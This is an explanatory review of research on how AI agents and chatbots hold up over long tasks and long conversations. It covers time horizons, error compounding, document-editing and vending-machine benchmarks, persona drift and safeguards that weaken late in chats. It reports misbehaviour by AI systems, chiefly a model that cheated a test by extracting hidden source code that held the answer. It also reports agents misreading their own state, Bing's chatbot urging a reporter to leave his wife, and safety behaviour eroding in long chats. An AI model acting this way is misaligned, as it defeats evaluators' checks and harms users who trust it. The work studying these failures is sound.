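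Repeated runs provide information that the curve doesn't. If a task has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, succeeding in both of two attempts at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, because both have probability exp(−2λ). This is true for easy and hard tasks, so it is also true for their average if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Requiring two successes in two attempts should therefore halve the horizon, and requiring four in four should cut it to a quarter. If each task had the same outcome on every run, requiring more successes would not change the horizon.

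Zhao reports that another researcher, Merlet Echavarría, made the comparison for four runs using METR's data. The 50% horizon for four successes out of four was about 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. If failure rates fell during a task, it should have been more than four times shorter. Zhao's own analysis found no statistically clear fall in the failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer data, this apparent rise disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

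The tasks themselves may also explain the results. If a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent, the results look the same as if the agent got worse halfway through. Separating the two explanations would require experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths. Zhao's paper is a preprint by a single author who used AI tools for much of the derivation, and the data can't confirm its assumption that the mix of difficulty stays the same. Still, its simplest point, which doesn't depend on the statistics, undercuts the claim that agents become steadier as they settle into a long task.

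### The longest tasks and the treatment of cheating

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In its release notes for the current suite, METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which have measured human times. None takes longer than 30 hours, so there is little data on tasks longer than the strongest agents' 50% point. The longest task-length estimates are also likely to be too high, since tasks whose length METR overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the range.

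A few tasks can change a model's time horizon a lot. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, almost entirely because this removed a handful of research-engineering problems on which the model had done well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those problems, and METR considers the successes legitimate.

How cheating is scored can matter even more. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

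| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

Leaving these runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

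### Errors that cause more errors, and errors that agents repair

The step arithmetic assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with an artificial task in which a model has to keep track of a running state. According to Peng and colleagues, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing more or fewer errors, keeping the format the same and testing the model at the same turn each time. Accuracy was higher after histories with fewer errors. Since the length was the same, the errors must have made the difference. This effect, called *self-conditioning*, fits the way language models work, because earlier mistakes are part of the text that the model continues.

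Self-conditioning matters in tasks where a single error can be tolerated or repaired, as in most office work. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at the first step, and each error adds one percentage point to that chance for all later steps. On average, it would make 1.7 errors over 100 steps, 6.3 over 200 and 18.8 over 300, compared with 1, 2 and 3 if the chance stayed at 1%. But the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37% in both cases, because the effect begins only after the first error. A test that fails the agent at its first mistake therefore can't detect self-conditioning.

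The artificial task doesn't show how common or how large the effect is in ordinary work. ChainSWE, a test that Peng and colleagues summarise, is closer to ordinary work. It has 304 software bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Each bug counts separately, so a longer chain would not by itself lower the percentage fixed.

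In the chained runs, agents failed on 663 later bugs, 318 of which the same systems had fixed when starting from correct code. They would probably have failed on some of those 318 in a second attempt anyway, because results often change between runs. But random variation can't account for a fall of 22 percentage points in the average. ChainSWE changes both the code and the text the model reads, so the cause may be broken code rather than self-conditioning.

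Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Repair seems to depend on outside feedback, such as a failed test or an error message. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to correct their own reasoning without such feedback don't reliably improve it.

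People's success may fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, human success was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. Ord calculated that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% success at 12 hours, but squaring the chance of success each time the length doubles gives 0.4%, so the contrast is greater than he thought. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve may combine results from people of different ability.

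### Is the length itself to blame?

A benchmark called SWE-Milestone contains 98 stages of software development from seven projects. Agents scored about 80% or higher when they attempted each stage from a clean, correct copy of the code. When they had to carry on from their own work, the best score was 38%. A drop of about this size could occur even if agents didn't get worse over long tasks. If a stage could succeed only after three earlier ones had, and each of the four had an 80% chance, the success rate would be 41%.

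Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons for a lower score on longer tasks:

- more steps have to succeed, although each is as easy as before;
- the individual steps of long tasks are harder;
- earlier work makes later steps harder, through errors, a cluttered history or damaged code.

Only the last is a failure specific to long runs, and a falling curve doesn't show whether it or one of the others is the cause. Developers can improve results in every case by making each step more accurate, but clearing the history or restoring correct code helps only if the history or the code is the problem.

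Their proposal is to predict the long run from its parts. Testers divide the task into stages, each with a clear test of success. They start the same agent, with the same tools and harness, at a checkpoint before each stage, where all the earlier work is already complete and correct. This gives a success rate q_i for every stage i. Multiplying these rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task, and full runs from beginning to end give the observed one. The *horizon residual* is the natural logarithm of their ratio:

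P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

If an agent has an 80% success rate on each of four repairs, its expected rate of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, meaning its success rate is about a quarter of what its short-stage results predict. A residual near zero means compounding explains the whole decline. A negative residual means full runs go better than predicted, perhaps because the agent corrects its errors along the way.

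Testers can also split the residual by stage by comparing each q_i with the success rate at that stage in full runs that reached it. If the contributions were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the third repair would account for the largest share. However, the damage may have happened earlier and only become visible at that repair.

As with pass^k, testers have to do the calculation for each task before averaging. Suppose an agent always succeeds at every stage of half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time at each stage of the other half. Its average stage rate is 80%, which would again suggest 41% for four stages. But the agent would be expected to complete 56% of the tasks, because it never fails the easy ones. Using the overall average would therefore make the agent seem to recover from errors when it doesn't, for the same reason that a mixture of easy and hard tasks flattens METR's curve.

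The residual is also imprecise when successes are rare. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate uncertainty formula gives a range of about 0.5 to 2.3 for the residual of 1.41. This means the agent could be doing anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times worse than expected. The range is wide mostly because a 10% success rate means only about five successful full runs.

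The choice of checkpoints can also change the result. Starting an agent at a given stage may reveal how to divide up the problem, which it would have to work out for itself in a full run. Running the stages separately may also give it more total time and more retries. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them. In their position paper, they did not measure any residuals themselves, and they found no earlier study that carried out the whole procedure.

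Even a well-measured residual doesn't show what caused it. In SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 very long software projects, agents condensed their history partway through 71 runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have succeeded, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The condensing may have lost information the agent needed, or agents may have condensed their history mainly in runs that were already going badly. To find out which, testers would have to condense the history in some runs and leave it intact in others, with the same task, code and budget.

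## Do the first few steps predict the later ones?

The first few steps of a long job are a good guide to which AI model will do best, but they don't reliably show how much will have gone wrong by the end. The evidence comes from tests in which models edit one document many times, receive a request piece by piece, continue a story, or run a simulated business for months.

### Editing one document twenty times

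To check a long editing job, someone would normally have to write out the correct result of every edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by choosing edits that have an exact reverse. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts and recipes to crystal structures and sheet music. It has 310 set-ups, each with a real document from the web and 5 to 10 possible edits. A test runs as follows:

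1. The model receives the document, along with some related files it doesn't need, and makes an edit. With a charity's accounts, for example, it might split the ledger into one file per category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives the result and the reverse instruction, which is to merge the files into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the rebuilt ledger with the original. A perfect model would restore all the content, so any difference in content is damage.
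4. The rebuilt ledger, including any damage, is the starting point for the next edit. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

Each kind of document has its own scoring program. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot. Because the score is a weighted measure of damage, 75 out of 100 doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are missing.

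The best three of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Results varied greatly between kinds of document. 17 of the models kept Python code essentially intact, but even Gemini reached the paper's threshold for delegated work, a score of 98, in only 11 of the 52 domains. A user who sees a model handle code well has therefore learned little about how it would handle other documents, such as accounts.

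Every edit takes place in a new session, so the conversation doesn't grow longer with each edit. The damage must come from the model having more chances to make an error, working on a document that already contains errors, or both.

### Good for ranking, poor for predicting the loss

Laban and colleagues conclude that short tests are not enough to understand how a model performs over a long job. In their main example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1), but after twenty they scored 48.3 and 64.1. In their other example, Gemini 3 Flash started 6.4 points behind Mistral Large 3 and finished 0.3 points ahead, which is practically a tie.

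Across all 19 models, however, the order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the published scores at two and at twenty interactions is about 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. Of the 171 pairs of models, 161 were in the same order both times, so a short test would usually have picked the better model.

Much of that agreement comes from comparing very weak models with very strong ones, since scores after two interactions ranged from 30.3 to 96.8. Six models scored between 90 and 93 at that point but finished between 48.3 and 66.1, and the rank correlation among those six is only 0.54. A slightly longer test would have predicted the final scores much better. After four interactions, the rank correlation with the final scores across all 19 models was 0.99, and GPT-5 had already dropped to 80.9 while Kimi was at 86.1.

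Predicting the size of the loss is harder. If a model kept the same fraction r of its score on every round trip, it would have r¹⁰ of its original score left after ten. The same arithmetic applies to tasks in which every step has to succeed.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 20, if the loss rate stayed constant | Actual score after 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | about 41 | 48.3 |
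| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | about 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | about 56 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | about 72 | 80.9 |

All 19 models did better than this rule predicts, GPT-5 by 7 points and Kimi by 25. Someone who saw only the first round trip and expected the document to stay in that condition would have been too optimistic by 43 points for GPT-5 and 27 for Kimi.

The loss probably slows for several reasons. Some documents are easier than others, and a mixture of easy and hard cases flattens the curve, as it may in METR's data. A model also can't lose the same ingredient twice. And with only 5 to 10 edits per document, later round trips often repeat earlier ones. But losses did continue in a longer experiment, where GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7 after 100 interactions. It would have been down to about 5 if it had kept losing at the rate of its first round trip in the main test.

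Short tests can also make a harmful working condition look harmless. Removing the unneeded files improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after twenty. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after twenty. Laban and colleagues say that document size and length of interaction compound multiplicatively, but ordinary accumulation could explain this result, because the effect of document size grew about fivefold over ten times as many interactions.

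### A clean start, then a large error

Individual documents lost most of their score to a few large errors, although the average scores make the decline look gradual. The paper calls a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. The better models had fewer critical failures and had them later.

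With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of documents had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 38.1% had at least one by the end. So about a third of the documents with no critical failure in the first round trip had one later. For GPT-5.4, the share was almost half. A user who carefully checked only the first result would miss all of these later failures.

The type of damage makes this worse. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced mistakes. A wrong figure in a complete, tidy ledger is harder to notice than a missing section.

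These results come from an artificial set-up in which nobody corrects mistakes along the way. In the main runs, the models also had no tools and had to write out the changed files in full, so they had many chances to alter something by accident. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools. But the harness was basic, and the models often still wrote out files instead of making small changes with code. A better harness might give a different result.

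The newest models in the study date from spring 2026. Final scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so the best models available now may well lose less than 25%.

### When the request arrives in pieces

Every instruction in DELEGATE-52 is complete, but people often start a conversation with a vague request and add the details later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects a model's answers. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, school mathematics and summarising documents.

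One of the problems asks how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until he is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours, but the correct answer is five.

Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times on each of 15 models, with another language model playing the user. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came all at once. When the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message, it kept about 95% of its original performance, so splitting the instruction had removed little information. The model even had one advantage in the conversations, because it could make several attempts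 and each conversation ended as soon as it answered correctly.

The study defines a model's *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of its ten scores for an instruction, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the conversations, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The models could still solve most of the problems in a good run, but their results varied much more from run to run.

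The definitions make this result more likely. Suppose a model passes a task in all ten runs when it gets the full instruction, but in only five of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its average score halves and its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100, yet its aptitude stays at 100. On a pass-or-fail task, aptitude falls only when successes almost disappear. The finding still matters to users, because it means the same conversation can go well one day and badly the next. The randomness setting, called temperature, doesn't fully explain the finding. A gap of about 30 points remained when temperature was zero for both the model and the simulated user.

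The models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on their own wrong answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in the ordinary conversations, 76.6 when the user repeated all the details in one last message, and 90.9 when the same details came in the first message of a new conversation. Since both messages contained the same information, the earlier exchange probably caused the 14-point difference between the last two scores. The effect resembles self-conditioning, in which a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would do better to start a new one with all the details in the first message.

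In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the problem appeared even in two-message conversations. The first reply to a vague request can therefore look finished even though it rests on guesses that the next message will contradict.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. It also reports a method that substantially reduces the drop. The earlier paper's results partly fit this explanation, since it found only a modest loss of aptitude. Its experiments deliberately didn't tell the models that more details were coming, and a person without that warning might also answer too soon. All 15 models it tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

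### Contradictions late in a story

A story gets harder to keep consistent as it goes on, because each scene adds facts that later scenes must not contradict. In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write interactive stories step by step, with the player's actions set by a fixed schedule. AI judges recorded a contradiction only if a passage conflicted with an established fact and the story didn't explain the change. For example, a character injured in one scene could be healthy in a later one if the story explained the recovery.

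A ten-step test would have missed 36.9% of the first contradictions that appeared by step 20 in stories by six Qwen models, and 56.1% in stories by six leading models from other developers. Most of what the test missed can be explained by its length, since it covers only half of the 20 steps. If the risk of a first contradiction were the same at every step, slightly under half of these contradictions would appear in the second ten steps. The leading models' share was a little higher than that, so later steps may have been somewhat riskier for them. The Qwen figure is lower partly because stories by the smaller models often broke off early, which left fewer of them to go wrong later.

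The kinds of error did change as the story went on. Early contradictions tended to be about who the characters were and how they were related, which the opening material had set out. Later ones were more often about a character's condition or facts about the world that had accumulated during the story. A short sample gives a model little opportunity to make errors of the later kind.

The percentages don't show how common contradictions were. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average consistency score of 99.0 out of 100, so a short test could miss very little. The judges' majority verdicts matched human labels 85.7% of the time on a sample of 120 stories, so some of the recorded contradictions are probably the judges' mistakes.

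### Several long runs of one model

Long runs of the same model can also end very differently. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine. It had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. None of this is difficult on any one day. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with only $476.

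In its best run, the agent tracked how fast each product sold and identified a rise in sales at weekends. In its shortest run, it acted as if an order had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine and moved to close the business. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

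The models in that study are now old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor to Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. Its developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The headline score is an average over five runs, so it doesn't show how much the runs differed.

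*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a separate benchmark, does report the spread for recent models. It gave each agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan, and let it run the business for 180 simulated days. Each of the five models had three runs in the same simulated world.

| Model | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
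| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% |

All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, so none of them collapsed as some of the 2025 runs did. But a simple program with fixed stock-control rules finished with 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five models did, and its results varied by only about 1% across three versions of the simulated world.

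Three runs are too few to measure a model's steadiness accurately. If results follow a bell curve, two equally steady models would show a difference as large as the one between Kimi K3 and GPT-6.1 Sol about one time in nine. The table is stronger evidence that large differences between runs still occur than that Kimi is the least steady of the five models.

Early profits were a poor guide to later ones in this test as well. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly per day in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. Shi and colleagues caution that stock levels and outside conditions had also changed by then, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

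The records of individual runs show agents failing to learn from their mistakes. On day 163 of one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when the warehouse had only three left. After the system rejected the orders, the model sensibly sent the three units to a single machine. On day 168, it issued the same four impossible orders and then made the same correction.

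## Does a model keep the same character in long conversations and new settings?

A language model usually keeps its character through ordinary working conversations but can lose it in long emotional or philosophical ones. How a model describes itself in one chat is also weak evidence of what it will do in another. A model's *character*, or persona, is its usual manner, the values it states, and the commitments it keeps, such as refusing to help with a fraud. This section leaves out changes between versions of a model, such as the 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

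A model can vary its replies and still keep the same character. A tutor can be gentle with a nervous pupil and brisk with a confident one, and still refuse to give either the answers to tomorrow's exam. The right behaviour depends on the relevant facts, which can change even when the wording of a request doesn't. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine calls for more care if the person asking has just talked about despair than if they are a nurse checking a chart.

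### Sydney and the fading instructions

In February 2023, Microsoft gave testers access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Over a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a reporter at the *New York Times*, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft reported that week that the chatbot could adopt an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, and soon limited each session to five turns. Roose's questions about the chatbot's hidden "shadow self" probably contributed too.

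In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li and colleagues gave chatbots *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, and had the chatbots talk to each other. Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds.

The proposed cause was fading attention. To choose the next token, a model runs many attention calculations, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. If every token had the same weight, a 200-token instruction would receive 20% of the total after 1,000 tokens and 2% after 10,000. Real weights are far from equal, so an old instruction can still have a strong influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) presents fading attention as a hypothesis and cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues in which several types of model followed instructions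 less well as conversations grew longer. But fading instructions can't be the whole explanation, because a model with no system prompt can also drift.

### A direction in the model's activity

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a measure of drift inside the model. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable features of the text. The team used three models whose internals anyone can inspect: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method had four steps:

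1. Each model played 275 characters, such as an editor or an oracle, and answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each character.
2. Another model read the answers and removed those that were out of character.
3. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each character. They did the same for answers the model gave in its normal role as an AI assistant.
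4. They subtracted the average of the fully played characters from the average of the normal answers. The result is the *Assistant Axis*.

A second analysis, which didn't single out the assistant, found a similar direction. Reviewers and consultants were at one end of the direction along which the characters differed most, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The normal assistant was almost at the reviewers' end. The arrangement of the characters was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

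To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers shifted a model's activations along it as the model wrote. When a prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was a language model. After a shift away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Shifting toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when told to play a harmful character.

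### Which conversations move a model

Other language models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. The tested models had no system prompt, so they had no early instructions to forget. They stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

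The same pattern appeared in individual messages. Technical questions, editing requests and how-to questions kept a model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. If they are right, changes of subject explain much of what looks like a model slowly losing its character.

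A model that has drifted from its usual character can also return to it. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and consistently gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Users therefore learn little from long, steady coding sessions about how a model would respond to someone in distress.

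A model can leave the assistant role without becoming dangerous. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen take on a role and then asked it a harmful question, Qwen's distance from the assistant end was only moderately correlated with the chance of a harmful answer (0.39 to 0.52 across the tests). Angels and demons were about equally far from that end, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply had been close to the assistant end.

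### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues then set a limit on how far a model could move from the assistant end. In some of the model's layers, a program replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula moves it to 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. The researchers call this *activation capping*.

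The best setting reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to put the model into a harmful role. Scores stayed steady on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is more reassuring because the limit was close to the average position of normal answers, so the program must have altered many harmless replies too. But the researchers compared many settings on these same tests and chose this one by its results, so the figures may be slightly too favourable.

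The evidence on gradual drift is thinner, because it comes from replays of a few conversations. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality, whereas with capping it answered more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. Both runs used the same user messages, but a real user might have replied differently to the more cautious answers.

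None of the three models was a leading model or used extended reasoning. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so developers can use it but users of commercial chatbots can't.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages.

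Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. It based these on real situations and chose ones likely to cause failures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe-response performance in long single conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

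OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how many failures remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company ran these tests itself, on cases it had selected for difficulty, so the results don't show how often the safeguards fail in everyday use. Replies are also hard to grade, and clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

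Part of the 2026 improvement came from making ChatGPT's answers depend more on the earlier conversation. OpenAI trained it to notice when signs of distress change the meaning of a later request that would look harmless on its own. OpenAI also added short safety notes that carry such warnings from one conversation to another. A test that measured stability by whether the answer stayed the same would count this as instability, even though a steady commitment to the user's safety requires it.

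OpenAI also reported, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that its models had been worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this skill helped a model stay aligned for longer. The company published no figures for this effect, but if it is right, training can reduce at least some of this forgetting.

### Changes that appear early

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for drift in 57 real working sessions with coding agents, the longest of which had 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, they copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and deleted the copy so the question couldn't affect the work. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched an AI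 assistant's usual manner.

In one example, a model that had read only filler answered that it had no favourite programming language. After a real session, it chose Python and praised its quick feedback. Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler.

In the full set of sessions, the shift had already appeared by the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Shuffled text and text from an unrelated session had a similar effect. This fits better with models picking up a more personal manner from the kind of text they have been reading than with models gradually losing their character, which should have made the shift grow with length.

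The size of the shift depended heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, but five judging models disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was only about 1% of the scale. The five judges agreed that some models drifted more than others. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 had almost none.

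This shift isn't obviously a fault. It would be normal for a colleague to name Python as a favourite after a day of shared work, and the models still identified themselves as AIs. The practical harm was more limited. In conversations without tools, some older models ignored a simple rule about output format or wrote much longer answers after reading the real session.

A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. But it included an explicit statement that they had no aesthetic preferences, so they scored high afterwards partly because they were following that instruction. On other formatting tasks, a placebo message that didn't mention the model's identity worked just as well.

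A model's replies can also change in a consistent way over a conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Replies from different models began close together but moved apart, with each model's replies shifting towards their own region. When the researchers repeated selected debates, each model's replies moved to similar regions again. For most models, this also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

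Part of the statistical evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks, and the repeated debates are better evidence. Ko and Geiping's separation score divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the average squared distance of one model's replies from their own centre. The first quantity always includes the second, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of replies would score 2. Ko and Geiping took the fact that every model scored above 1 as evidence of separation, but models would score above 1 even without it.

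When different models debated, each model's style also depended on its partner. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. The opening turns alone would not have shown how a model would end up or how much its partner would change it.

### Stated values and personality tests

A model can also be consistent within one conversation but give different answers in separate ones. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang asked models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across rewordings of the same question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages. The models were relatively consistent, though more so on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia.

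Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell were more sceptical in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that results from surveys of cultural values were unstable when the question format changed, and that a model's answers about some values didn't predict its answers about others. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model can give similar answers to most versions of a question and still vary enough to make a comparison with people from a particular country unreliable.

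Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave models problems in Korean involving students, some of which posed ethical conflicts. They then showed each model its own earlier decision and asked again. Newer models reversed their decision 38.5% of the time on average. When a prompt first made them sort the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals, the rate fell to 6.9%. This is a preprint testing the researchers' own method, and they don't claim the steadier decisions were better. Some reversals may have corrected a mistake.

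Personality questionnaires, which ask people how well various statements describe them, have similar problems when given to language models. Tosato and colleagues tested more than 25 models in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025) and found that changing the order of the questions was enough to shift the scores. Scores varied substantially even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. However, Serapio-García and colleagues found in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) that larger models trained to follow instructions could give reliable personality scores under some prompts.

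Even stable self-report scores may not predict how a model behaves. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made their self-reports more stable and more like people's. But the self-reports didn't reliably predict the models' behaviour in tasks that measured, among other things, risk-taking and the tendency to agree with others. Giving a model a persona changed its self-description in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did.

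A model can describe itself more consistently than it behaves. Training teaches it to call itself a careful and honest assistant, which is easy to learn because the description barely changes, whereas being careful with a tax return and being honest with an insistent user require quite different text. Within a single chat, a model also continues from its own text, so its statements about itself tend to match its earlier ones. That agreement is therefore weak evidence of a lasting trait.

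A model may apply an idea one way when it produces an answer and another way when it judges one. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models for this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. In one task, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then solve its own question. Models sometimes rewrote the question correctly but then chose a different answer. The study covered concepts such as drug interactions and rules of probability, and did not test character. But honesty and fairness are concepts too, so a model could describe them one way and apply them another.

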